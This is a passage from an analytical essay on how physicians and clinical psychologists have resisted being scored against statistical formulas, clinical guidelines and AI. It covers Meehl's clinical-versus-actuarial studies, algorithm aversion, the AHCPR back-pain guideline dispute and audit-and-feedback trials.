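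Poor results from doctors and AI together have been blamed partly on algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override a formula's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. This psychological tendency could explain resistance even where a profession has nothing to defend. But jurisdiction theory also predicts more resistance from highly trained experts, so the pattern doesn't favor either explanation.

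The American Medical Association (AMA) released its framework the same month. "The objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today," the association writes in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It wants to preserve physicians' "enduring responsibilities", which are clinical judgment, stewardship of technology, human connection, leading changes in medical practice and advancing the profession. It argues that the physician's responsibility for judgment becomes more important as technology takes over more information processing. As Abbott would expect, the AMA is redefining the profession, treating the tasks on which AI can outscore doctors as negotiable and the rest as the core.

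The framework is also a claim to control, since it would have physicians help define which work stays physician-led and where human oversight "remains essential". AMA's *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role*, a companion document, leaves clinical professionals to set the competencies and standards for working alongside AI. AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* adds a policy of working with specialty societies, regulators and developers on how to evaluate and validate AI that supports clinical decisions. The professional elite Freidson describes would write most of these definitions and standards.

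Doctors have a good case for taking part, since they know which errors hurt patients. But a profession that sets the standards for both the AI and its overseers controls both sides of any comparison between them. The framework asks physicians to contribute to the "continuous evaluation" of care that uses technology, but does not propose to measure how well they oversee that technology. The preparations had the same gap. The AMA's partner, the Digital Medicine Society (2026), listed articulating physicians' "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities" as an objective of their joint session in May. The organisers assumed that such responsibilities exist and asked participants to describe them.

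The dispute became more public in the autumn. Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, reports that the AMA and five specialty societies issued a joint statement on 30 September. The day before, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told a summit in Washington that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He argued that a patient's record can run to a thousand pages, which an AI can read but a doctor with six minutes for the visit can't. Another speaker, from OpenAI, said it was malpractice not to get such an opinion.

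The six groups objected to claims that AI is inherently better informed than physicians, or that physicians can't be trusted to decide without consulting it first. They said such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". They were right that Kennedy had overreached, since a comparison on particular tasks can't show that AI is better informed than every doctor about every patient. But their complaint was about the claims' effect on trust, and a true claim can still damage trust. The groups also argued that physicians evaluate patients in context, ask questions and take responsibility for the care they provide. An accuracy score could test some of that, since a doctor who uses context well should make better decisions.

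None of this is a rejection of AI. In an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians that Littrell cites, 81% used AI professionally, and 85% wanted a say in its adoption in their practice. Those figures fit a profession that welcomes advice and wants to keep control. But they don't cover scoring, and the statements of 2026 were mostly responses to the threat of replacement.

The physician Robert Wachter conceded more to Emanuel and co-authors than the associations did. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) reprints a passage from his first reply, in which he accepted that AI given a curated set of facts will often outperform humans, and that "we doctors may sometimes get in the way". He also expects AI to learn to assemble the important facts from a messy real case, which many doctors had until recently assumed would remain a human skill. But he objects that diagnosing and choosing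 treatments are only part of what patients value in a doctor. He compares doctors to a hotel doorman, whose services beyond opening the door become obvious only after the hotel has replaced him with an automatic door.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that an unnecessary doorman is harmless, whereas doctors who overrule a better AI injure people. They cite Zeltzer's study of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient by online chat and recommended treatment, and then a physician with access to that recommendation saw the patient. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. The study is closer to oversight than most comparisons because the physicians made the final decision, though they may not have read the AI's advice.

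The disagreement is about whether a doctor's other contributions outweigh any accuracy lost by keeping the doctor involved. Emanuel and Baker-Butler pose that question themselves, and measuring accuracy can settle only half of it. In his first reply, Wachter cited an Oxford study to suggest that AI might miss important facts when it questions patients directly. He now says the disagreement is about what doctors offer beyond diagnosis and treatment. A sceptic could see this shift as a profession retreating to whatever nobody has measured yet, though an honest critic of bad measures would also concede the tasks that AI can do well.

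The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman take the argument about unmeasurable work furthest, in an *Annals of Internal Medicine* commentary summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that managing a patient's care has no single correct answer, because it means choosing which risks that patient should take. A doctor may have good reasons to depart from the technically correct treatment, and "someone must answer for that deviation". They consider this accountability the clinician's lasting role.

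Professions have a strong argument against using reference answers to score their members. The textbook treatment can be wrong for a patient who prefers a shorter life at home to a longer one in hospital, and a score that ignored the preference would penalise a good doctor. The argument is weaker against scoring of any kind, because doctors can't answer for their deviations from the textbook unless somebody records them and finds out how the patients fared. A hospital that did so would already have most of what it needs to score its doctors' overrides.

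## Clinical psychologists and the statistical formula

For seventy years, clinical psychologists have faced the kind of comparison that doctors now face, though usually with an equation or a printed table. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts of a case mentally, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. Actuarial prediction applies a fixed statistical rule to the facts, so anyone who uses it on the same case gets the same forecast.

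The American psychologist Paul Meehl framed the dispute in lasting terms in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether an equation or a clinician's general impression gave better forecasts when both used the same facts. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a later article, credits him with making this a central question in applied psychology. Meehl separated the kind of information from the way someone combines it, whereas defenders of clinical judgment often took the dispute to be about whether tests were better than interviews. Clinicians and equations can both use a test score. They can also both use a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn, though someone must first code the note as a number for the equation.

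*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes several of the early comparisons. In 1941 Wittman tested a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Staff rated the items from the patient's history and a psychiatric examination. Wittman weighted the items by judgment, guided by earlier studies. The psychiatrists made their forecasts at a conference before treatment began, and staff judged the results at a meeting afterwards.

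| Outcome after treatment | Psychiatrists correct | Scale correct | Scale's lead | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 38 points | 56 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 45 points | 66 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 39 points | 51 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 12 points | 31 |
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 36 points | 139 |

Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 278 times (81%) and the psychiatrists about 153 times (45%). If the psychiatrists had overseen the scale and always used their own forecasts instead, they would have lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points. Grove and Meehl suspect that even this result overstates the psychiatrists' accuracy, because the outcome ratings were probably not independent of the forecasts.

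Many of the scale's items were themselves psychiatric impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense. The psychiatrists therefore did much worse than a scale built from the kind of observations they made every day, which suggests that they went wrong in combining the observations.

Other early results were closer. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used only an aptitude test and high school grades. The counsellors had these plus several more tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did and men's grades worse. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess had counted how many of 21 factors were favourable for each of 3,000 parolees. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse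 at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable share of the cases undecided, whereas the count produced a forecast for every prisoner. Anyone scoring experts has to decide in advance how to treat the cases they decline, or experts who decline hard cases will look more accurate than they are.

### What the meta-analyses found

Meehl's book covered about 20 such studies. Meehl counted one as a win for the clinicians, but a reviewer found a statistical error in that study, and the corrected result was a tie. In all the others, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better. The book alarmed clinicians and led to decades of further comparisons. Some were by researchers, including Meehl, who hoped to find a case where the clinician won.

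Grove and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis in 2000, four years after Grove and Meehl summarised it. It covered 617 comparisons from 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure and football results. Each study had to test the clinician and the formula on the same people. The formula could never have more information than the clinician, and in most studies it had less. The researchers converted every result to a common scale, took the median difference within each study, and counted a difference of at least 0.1 units as a clear win. A clinician who is right 50% of the time and a formula that is right 60% of the time are about 0.1 units apart.

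On this test the formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and the other 64 were near ties. In the 2000 paper, the formulas' average advantage was about 10%, and they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at mental health practitioners, using 92 effect sizes from 67 studies across 56 years of research. Formulas were somewhat more accurate than practitioners overall, and 13% more accurate in the most stringent set of 48 effect sizes. Wittman's 36-point gap was therefore far from typical. In roughly half of Grove's studies, a clinic that switched to the formula would have seen little change in accuracy.

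Grove and Meehl count near ties in accuracy in the formula's favor because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that reaching a decision by case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. In another of their examples, however, the clinician would cost less for the same accuracy. A commercial service charged about $30 to interpret a personality test by computer, while a clinician paid $30 an hour could do it in 10 to 40 minutes.

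The eight studies in which clinicians beat the formula give little indication of where clinicians can be expected to match or beat it. The studies had no field or type of expert in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed the results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. Ægisdóttir and colleagues did find that the gap between clinicians and formulas varied with what was being predicted, the setting, the type of formula and the amount of information available. In medicine, the few studies that compare diagnostic rules with doctors' judgment on particular diseases rarely find the rules superior. Often doctors and rules just use different thresholds for diagnosis, so one clears more healthy patients and the other misses fewer sick ones. Which is better then depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

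Experience and years of training made little or no difference to how well clinicians did against the formula. A hospital that appoints its most senior people to check an AI can't assume that seniority will help them outperform it.

An important reason a crude formula can outperform trained clinicians is that they apply their own judgment inconsistently. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg examined the judgments of 29 clinicians who had used personality test profiles to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments to imitate how that person weighed the scores. Each of the 29 equations diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinician it imitated. The clinicians' weights were reasonable, but the equations applied them the same way to every patient. The improvement is small, but it has appeared in 15 studies.

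### The objections

Grove and Meehl list 17 objections they had heard from clinicians, with a reply to each. They were parties to the dispute and their tone is often scornful, but most of the replies are sound.

A common objection was that good clinicians use both methods, so there is no need to choose between them. Grove and Meehl answer that the two methods often disagree about a particular person. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school can't both admit and reject the applicant. This is right, but an overseer can still use both methods by seeing the formula's answer first and deciding when to override it, which is now common.

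Some clinicians objected that no formula existed for their task, or that one developed elsewhere might fail on their patients. Grove and Meehl grant that nobody can use a formula that doesn't exist. When one does exist, they expect it to be somewhat less accurate in a new clinic, but usually still more accurate than the clinicians. A clinic that doubts this could check by having a trainee or clerk count the hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

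The most philosophical objection was that statistics describe groups, while a clinician treats one unique person. Grove and Meehl ask how a patient would react to a physician who recommended an operation but refused, on those grounds, to say how often it kills. They admit that it is hard to choose which group to compare the patient with. An insurer estimating Meehl's chance of dying within a year could start with white men of 75, then narrow the group to those with a damaged heart valve, then to those who also walk five miles a day, and the probability would change each time. Ten such yes-or-no facts define 1,024 groups, most of them too small to give a stable figure. But this difficulty doesn't favour clinical judgment, because a clinician's experience also consists of other patients, remembered less exactly.

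Others objected that formulas are cold. Grove and Meehl reply that a doctor who picks an antibiotic because of trial results can still be kind to the patient, and that choosing a less accurate method because it feels warmer puts the practitioner's feelings first. They answer the claim that therapists want to change behaviour, not predict it, by pointing out that choosing a treatment involves predicting its effects. Both replies are sound for forecasts, but they don't address the argument, which Parsons and Rodman now make for doctors, that somebody still has to decide which risks a particular patient should take.

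Some clinicians accepted the studies but said the results didn't apply to them personally. If only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, a clinician who claims to be one of them needs a record of past forecasts to support the claim. Grove and Meehl call the claim narcissistic without that record. Others said clinicians would beat the formula if they learned of their mistakes. Goldberg had tested this in an earlier study by giving judges immediate feedback on 861 cases, and their accuracy still did not come close to that of an equation that gave four test scores equal weight.

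Grove and Meehl describe the debate as a series of retreats, in which clinicians met each negative finding by imagining a better study that would vindicate them. People defending their control over the work would be expected to behave much like this. However, the 17 objections came from many people over decades, so the list can't show that any one psychologist moved from each to the next. At least one prominent critic conceded instead. Robert Holt, who had argued with Meehl for 40 years, wrote in 1986 that clinicians who still believed they could outpredict a suitable computer program were foolish and at times unethical.

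### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule the formula. In an example from his 1954 book, a sociologist's equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with 84%. An equation can't include every rare fact of this sort, but together such facts may affect a good number of cases.

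Clinicians seized on the example. Grove and Meehl reply that on yes-or-no forecasts, departing from the formula helps only if more than half of the departures are right, and the same arithmetic applies to an overseer's overrides. In the studies, clinicians did either no better than the formula or worse, so their departures can't usually be right. Clinicians miss this because they remember the formula's errors that they could have prevented and forget the correct forecasts that they would have overturned.

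The broken leg is a misleading model for most departures from the formula because both the injury and its effect are nearly certain. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows what it prevents. A therapist who thinks a patient has begun to improve may be wrong about the improvement and about what it predicts. The starting forecast also determines how strong the new evidence must be. If the professor has an 84% chance of going out, the odds are 5.25 to 1, so a new fact justifies predicting a night at home only if it is more than 5.25 times as common among similar people who stay in as among those who go out. A hip cast easily meets that threshold, but seeming tired at lunch almost certainly doesn't.

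Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in the argument. Most disagreements between a clinician and a formula may come from inconsistent weighing of ordinary facts rather than from a special fact. Suppose the two disagree on 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts, and the clinician is right in 80 of those cases and the formula in 120. The clinician's overall accuracy is then four percentage points lower. Suppose also that 20 of the 200 cases involved a special fact, and that the clinician was right in 18 of them. If the clinician had overridden the formula only in those 20 cases, their accuracy would have been 1.6 points higher than the formula's. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest teaching clinicians to follow the formula by default and to set a high threshold for overriding it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether this worked.

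Hoffman, Kahn and Li later came close to testing it in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). They studied 15 firms that hired workers for low-skilled service jobs and had introduced a test that rated applicants as green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whomever they liked, and the researchers could see an override whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. With the test, new workers stayed in the job about 15% longer. Managers who overrode the test more often hired workers who left sooner. If managers had mostly been acting on good private information, those workers should have stayed longer.

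These overrides were deliberate, and the managers had met the applicants, while the test used only their answers, so the study is better evidence about oversight than most of the clinical comparisons. But length of stay is only one part of being a good worker, and a manager may have knowingly accepted a shorter stay in exchange for other qualities. The finding is also an average across overrides, so some managers may have correctly spotted exceptions that the test missed, even if many of the exceptions they saw were imagined.

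### What psychologists adopted

By 2009 the case for formulas had been in print for 55 years. Vrieze and Grove's *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (2009) asked 491 members of the American Psychological Association's clinical division how they made predictions, and 183 replied. Of those, 98% used clinical prediction and 31% used formulas. The most common reason they gave for not using formulas was that they thought the method was conceptually misguided, so they objected to the idea itself and not only to lacking a formula or the time to apply one.

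Graduate training seemed to matter. How much a psychologist's teachers had discussed formulas accounted statistically for nearly all the other relationships that Vrieze and Grove found. But when they built a model to predict who used formulas and tested it on new data, none of the predictors held up, including training. With 183 respondents, the link to training is plausible but not established.

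Grove and Meehl thought that some resistance to statistical prediction came from fear for jobs and from damaged self-image. They wrote that if 18 of the 20 social workers who write reports for a court could be replaced, all 20 had reason to worry. But they blamed poor scientific education most, because many practitioners had never heard that anyone had compared clinical judgment with statistical formulas. This ignorance is hard to separate from professional self-interest. As Freidson stressed, a profession controls its own training, so its teachers decide whether students learn of evidence against its judgment.

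Lilienfeld, Ritschel and colleagues (2013), in *Why many clinical psychologists are resistant to evidence-based practice*, are kinder to the practitioners. They deal with a related reluctance, to let research guide the choice of treatment, and argue that it typically reflects neither ignorance nor hostility to ideas. They name six sources:

- Therapists trust what they see, and credit a treatment with improvements that would have happened anyway.
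- Some hold mistaken beliefs about human nature, for instance about how far early childhood determines later life.
- Many misunderstand how probabilities for a group apply to an individual.
- Some expect sceptics to prove that an untested therapy fails, when its supporters ought to show that it works.
- Many have a distorted idea of what evidence-based practice requires.
- Practical obstacles get in the way, including lack of time and the difficulty of the statistics.

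Therapists who watch their patients improve believe they already have a favourable record of their results. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite a survey in which 508 psychologists rated how much different sources influenced their treatment decisions, on a scale where 1 was the strongest agreement. Past clinical experience averaged 1.53, colleagues' advice 2.70 and research on treatment outcomes 2.86. In an older survey, 48% of psychotherapists named experience with clients as their most useful source of information, and 4% named psychotherapy research. A therapist who ranks evidence this way could see a score based on a few hundred recorded forecasts as a poor substitute for what they already know.

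### Do people reject algorithms in general?

Psychologists may have reacted as most people would. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave this reaction its usual name in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their main experiments, people used business students' application data to forecast how well the students had done. They could then stake a cash bonus on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did. They lost confidence faster in a model than in a person after similar mistakes.

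If that carries over to the workplace, showing overseers that the AI has outscored them may not persuade them to trust it. In 2018, the same team found a partial remedy. People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. Unlike in Dietvorst's experiments, the participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail. An overseer of AI is an expert whose job is to look for the AI's errors, so both reasons for giving its advice less weight apply.

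Still, many experts do not show this aversion. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people choosing between AI and human advice on ethical dilemmas preferred the AI advice 57% of the time. The experts among them preferred it 55.5% of the time, but the uncertainty range was wide enough to include a strong preference either way.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (October 2026) reports the most direct result on doctors, from a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, who train other physicians. They rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. This is hard to reconcile with a deep aversion to machines among experts.

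In some recent trials, clinicians resisted AI advice too little. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore by Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Those who could consult accurate AI suggestions on every case averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score. Those who could consult suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors on three cases averaged 73.3%. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI predictions lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 American clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. An overseer has to avoid both following faulty advice, as these clinicians did, and ignoring a helpful formula, as the psychologists did.

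### Is slow adoption a refusal to be scored?

Slow adoption of the formula is, on its own, weak evidence that psychologists refused to be scored. Almost all the comparisons since 1928 were done for research and scored clinicians as a group. No employer in this history proposed to record each psychologist's forecasts and use the results to decide pay, promotion or who kept the right to practise, so psychologists had no such scoring to refuse. They also faced no penalty for ignoring the formula, and learning to use it took effort.

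People also have reason to avoid a tool if using it could hurt their reputation, even when no one is measuring them against it. Medical Economics (2025) reports an experiment in which 276 clinicians read about a physician managing a patient's diabetes. They rated the physician's skill lower the more visibly the physician depended on AI. A psychologist who deferred to a statistical table may have risked the same loss of respect from colleagues.

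Quick adoption is no better as evidence of consent. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), doctors who reported using AI at work used it mostly for documentation and summaries, which involve no diagnosis to mark right or wrong. Of those surveyed, 88% said that validation of AI's safety and efficacy was important to its adoption. Wanting the AI tested doesn't mean they would agree to be tested alongside it.

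Grove and Meehl write as though few clinics ever kept the tally they recommended. Any clinic could easily have kept one, and it would have settled whether its clinicians were the exception they often claimed to be. Not keeping one looks more like avoiding a score than the low use of formulas does, though a clinic had little reason to collect the figures if no one demanded them.

Life insurers had such a reason, because they lose money when a forecast is wrong. Their examining physicians supply the medical facts and make a recommendation, but the company overrides that recommendation when it conflicts with a strong actuarial finding.

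## Doctors and clinical guidelines

Psychologists could ignore the statistical formula partly because nobody who paid them insisted on it. Doctors were less free to ignore research, because governments and insurers paid for much of what they prescribed and wanted to know whether it worked. From the early 1990s, a movement called evidence-based medicine asked doctors to trust systematic studies over their own impressions. Its supporters used reviews of those studies to write clinical guidelines, which recommend how to treat a given condition. Unlike an AI, a guideline doesn't assess individual patients, but anyone with a patient's records can use it to check what the doctor did.

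### Where the senior doctor's opinion now ranked

*Evidence-Based Medicine* (1992) illustrates the change with a 43-year-old man who has just had his first seizure and fears another. In the old way, the junior doctor asks a more senior one, who says the risk is high but can't put a number on it. In the new way, she spends half an hour and $2.68 on a computer search and finds a sound study. She can then tell the patient that his risk is between 43% and 51% in the first year, and probably under 20% once he has gone 18 months without a seizure.

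The senior doctor's answer wasn't wrong, but the junior doctor had previously had no way to check it. The new approach gave her one that didn't depend on anyone's rank. The Working Group, based mainly at McMaster University in Canada, wrote that this approach put "a much lower value on authority".

Evidence-based medicine ranks evidence by how likely it is to mislead. For questions about treatment, the best evidence is a systematic review, which gathers and appraises all the relevant randomised trials. A single randomised trial comes next. Chance decides which patients in a trial get the treatment, so treated and untreated patients should otherwise be alike. Studies of patients whose doctors chose the treatment rank lower, because doctors may choose it for patients who were going to recover anyway. A doctor's own unsystematic experience and reasoning from how the body works rank lowest. The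 order changes with the question. For example, a doctor who wants to know how a disease usually develops needs a study that follows patients from an early stage rather than a trial.

Experienced doctors kept an important role. The Working Group thought that skill in taking a history or examining a patient could never come from research alone, and that many parts of practice would never be properly tested. But McMaster began to grade its senior doctors on how they taught the new method. On its form, a doctor who seldom cited evidence for decisions was "unsatisfactory", and one who always did so, or who admitted the evidence's limits, was "excellent". The form did not measure whether those decisions were right. The Working Group acknowledged that many colleagues remained sceptical, and that nobody had yet shown that patients of evidence-based doctors ended up healthier.

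### The cookbook objection

Many doctors called the result "cookbook medicine", meaning that doctors follow the same recipe for every patient. Some also suspected that managers would use it to cut costs. Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996) gave the best-known reply in *Evidence based medicine*. They defined the practice as combining the best outside evidence with the individual doctor's expertise and the patient's choice. They argued that evidence could inform expertise but never replace it, because only expertise could decide whether a study applied to a particular patient. They wrote that doctors who feared recipes imposed from above would find the movement's advocates "joining them at the barricades". They also pointed out that the most effective treatment might well be the more expensive one.

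They also disagreed with doctors who said that everyone already worked this way, pointing out that doctors differed strikingly in how often they gave the same treatments. Keeping up with general medicine would have meant reading 19 articles every day of the year, but British consultants reported reading for less than an hour a week.

This is a good description of how a careful doctor works, but it makes that doctor the only judge of when the evidence applies, so any departure from the evidence can pass as expertise. Psychologists had used Meehl's broken-leg example in the same way. Sackett and colleagues offered no method for telling a wise departure from a habitual one, and a hospital would need one before it could score doctors on their departures.

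Most clinicians did not share this well-known objection. *Clinicians' attitudes to clinical practice guidelines* (Farquhar, Kofa and Slutsky, 2002) pooled 30 surveys with 11,611 responses. On average, 75% of clinicians found guidelines a helpful source of advice, while 34% thought they reduced autonomy or amounted to cookbook medicine. More clinicians worried about how other people would use guidelines, with 53% believing they were meant to cut costs and 41% expecting more lawsuits or disciplinary action.

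### The back-pain guideline

The worst fight over a guideline began in the United States. In 1989 Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) to study which treatments worked and to help produce guidelines. Both parties hoped it would restrain costs, according to an account in Washington Monthly. Back pain was a natural subject because patients' care depended heavily on which kind of doctor they saw. Rheumatologists ordered blood tests, neurologists tested the nerves and surgeons ordered scans.

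AHCPR convened a panel of 23 people, including doctors, nurses, physical therapists, chiropractors and a consumer representative. Their guideline, *Acute Lower Back Problems in Adults* (1994), covered only pain that had lasted less than three months. The panel advised against scans in the first four weeks unless there were signs of something serious, such as a fracture or tumour. It recommended staying active, with non-prescription painkillers or spinal manipulation for relief. It expected surgery in the first three months to help only patients with serious spinal disease, or with severe sciatica and a compressed nerve that scans confirmed. It noted that 80% of patients with sciatica eventually recover, with or without surgery.

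AHCPR (1994) graded how well its statements were supported. An A meant that several good studies supported a statement, and a D meant that the panel had relied on its own interpretation where research was lacking. In the foreword, the agency left every decision to the practitioner, who had to consider the individual patient's circumstances.

Surgeons had already begun to object. A research team funded by the agency had reviewed studies of spinal fusion, an operation that joins two or more vertebrae. It found no evidence to support the operation and reported that complications were common. The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record* quotes a *Health Affairs* history of the agency on the surgeons' response. In 1994 a committee of the North American Spine Society, their main professional group, attacked the review's methods in the journal *Spine*. The committee also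 worried that insurers or regulators might use the conclusions to limit fusions, and said the agency had wasted taxpayers' money.

Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon from Virginia, then founded a lobbying group called the Center for Patient Advocacy, which organised letters to Congress. Kahanovitz also treated a member of Representative Henry Bonilla's staff, and Bonilla became one of three House members who led the effort to end the agency's funding. Sofamor Danek, which made the screws that surgeons use in many fusions, asked a court to block publication of the guideline.

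Republicans had just won control of the House and were looking for programmes to cut. In 1995 the House voted to give the agency nothing, and opponents called it the "Agency for High Cost Publications and Research". After other professional societies lobbied for the agency, the Senate restored it with less money. Washington Monthly puts the cut at 21% of a $159 million budget, which would have left about $126 million. Richard Deyo, an internist who had sat on the panel, puts the cut at 25% in the slides for a later talk, *Hope or Hype*, and says the agency started no new projects for years. The trade magazine Managed Care (1999) wrote that Congress had halved the budget.

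The agency stopped writing guidelines. Government Executive's *Reinventing a Health Agency* (1997) quotes the *Chicago Tribune*'s judgment that the agency "was nearly destroyed" over the back-pain guideline. *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003) recounts that it became a clearing house for other people's research, and that Congress renewed it in 1999 with overwhelming support, under a new name without the word "policy". In 2025, AcademyHealth, an association of health services researchers, listed the agency among those that a federal reorganisation might abolish or shrink.

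### Were the surgeons right?

Some surgeons told Congress that the panel was biased. The charge was weak, because the chair was an orthopaedic surgeon and the published list of members includes two more orthopaedic surgeons and three neurosurgeons, although Deyo later counted only four surgeons. The profession was also divided. According to the chiropractic publisher MPA Media, the American Association of Neurological Surgeons announced its support when the guideline came out. Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Undergoes Reconstructive Surgery* reports that a spokesman for the same association complained that the panel had "overstepped" on surgery. Both sources serve chiropractors, who had reason to like a guideline that recommended manipulation.

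Surgeons who believed in fusion had a better argument, and could fairly have complained in 1994 that the reviewers were treating a lack of evidence as evidence that the operation didn't work. Fusion had mostly not been tested properly. A large trial published in 2007 suggested that it might be slightly better than non-surgical treatment for one condition, in which a vertebra slips forward, but the trial didn't cover worn discs, the most common reason for the operation. Deyo himself, as Washington Monthly quotes him, thought fusion "only modestly effective".

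But the reviewers had recommended randomised trials, which would have settled the matter. The surgeons campaigned instead to close the agency that might have paid for them. Their fear about insurers was realistic. *Making a case for better management of back pain* (1996) reports that by March 1996 case managers were already using the guideline to deal with patients who came for back surgery. This threatened surgeons' income and control of their work, but it had no bearing on whether the guideline was correct.

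An earlier dispute also suggests that doctors judged such research by its consequences. In 1993, eye surgeons' groups attacked a study of cataract outcomes that the agency had funded. They stopped once the study's data helped them discredit a government report on unnecessary cataract surgery and make a consulting firm withdraw a guideline that insurers had used to refuse payment.

### How far practice changed

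Surgeons performed 303,000 spinal fusions in 2006, 127% more than in 1997. Washington Monthly presents this as a sign that surgeons ignored the guideline. The increase doesn't prove that, because the panel dealt with pain of under three months and surgeons usually operate on pain that has lasted longer. Money may explain more of the rise, since the median hospital charge was $42,000 and some back surgeons earned over $1 million a year.

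Most guidelines met no organised resistance, but doctors often failed to follow these as well. In *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?*, Cabana, Rand and colleagues (1999) collected 120 surveys and sorted the reasons into seven kinds, from not knowing about the guideline to practical obstacles such as lack of time. The table leaves out the practical obstacles, which varied too much to summarise in a line, and splits disagreement with the guideline into two categories.

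| Reason for not following a guideline | Cases in which at least 10% of doctors gave it |
|---|---|
| Didn't know that the guideline existed | 36 of 46 |
| Didn't know what was in it | 28 of 31 |
| Disagreed with that guideline | 29 of 47 |
| Disagreed with guidelines in general | 41 of 43 |
| Doubted that they could carry it out | 15 of 19 |
| Doubted that it would help patients | 7 of 8 |
| Were used to doing something else | 14 of 14 |

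Doctors objected more readily to guidelines as an idea than to any particular guideline. In surveys about guidelines in general, doctors commonly complained that they were like cookbooks or reduced their autonomy. An institution might therefore meet more opposition if it asked overseers whether they accepted scoring in principle than if it introduced a specific score. But most of the surveys asked about only one kind of reason, so they can't show which kind mattered most.

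Doctors also overestimated how well they followed guidelines. In *Predicting physician guideline compliance*, they put their compliance at 65% on average, while their patients' charts showed 54%. The 54% figure is close to the best-known national one, from *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (2003), in which McGlynn and colleagues found that patients had received 55% of recommended care. *CareTrack* (2012) found 57% in Australia.

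Change was also slow. Balas and Boren estimated in 2000 that research takes an average of 17 years to reach practice. The figure is often repeated, though they got it by adding up separate estimates for each stage, from submitting a paper to routine use. Dropping a treatment can take just as long. *The slow de‐implementation of non‐evidence‐based treatments in low back pain hospital care* followed Dutch hospitals from 1991 to 2018 and found them slow to abandon back-pain treatments that the evidence didn't support, even though the first Dutch guidelines appeared in 1995. In 2024, *Development of a low back pain care pathway in an academic hospital system* still listed unfamiliarity, distrust and conflict with a doctor's training as reasons guidelines fail to change care.

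These figures are adherence rates, the share of cases in which the doctor did what the guideline recommended. They don't show how often doctors were wrong, because they count good departures from the guideline together with careless ones. An overseer's rate of agreement with an AI has the same limitation. If 55% of patients get the recommended treatment, some of the other 45% have a sound reason to go without it, and the usual records rarely show how many.

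### Showing doctors their own results

Audit and feedback means measuring professionals' practice against a standard and showing them the result. Health services have used it for decades, usually to improve practice rather than to punish, and researchers have tested it far more thoroughly than any other form of measurement in this history. The 2012 version of the Cochrane review *Audit and feedback* (Ivers et al.) covered 140 randomised trials and found a median improvement of 4.3 percentage points.

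The 2025 update of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* includes 292 trials, four-fifths of them on physicians. Most dealt with prescribing or ordering tests. Across 558 outcomes, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. A quarter of the outcomes stayed the same or got worse, and a quarter improved by more than 8.6 points. After weighting the studies by size, the reviewers estimated a mean improvement of 6.2 points, with a confidence interval from 4.1 to 8.2. If doctors were giving a recommended drug to 60 of every 100 suitable patients, feedback would typically lead them to give it to about six more.

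How the feedback was given seems to have mattered. It worked better when it

- covered the individual doctor's own practice, not a team's
- compared the doctor with the best performers or a set target
- involved a respected colleague whom the doctor already knew
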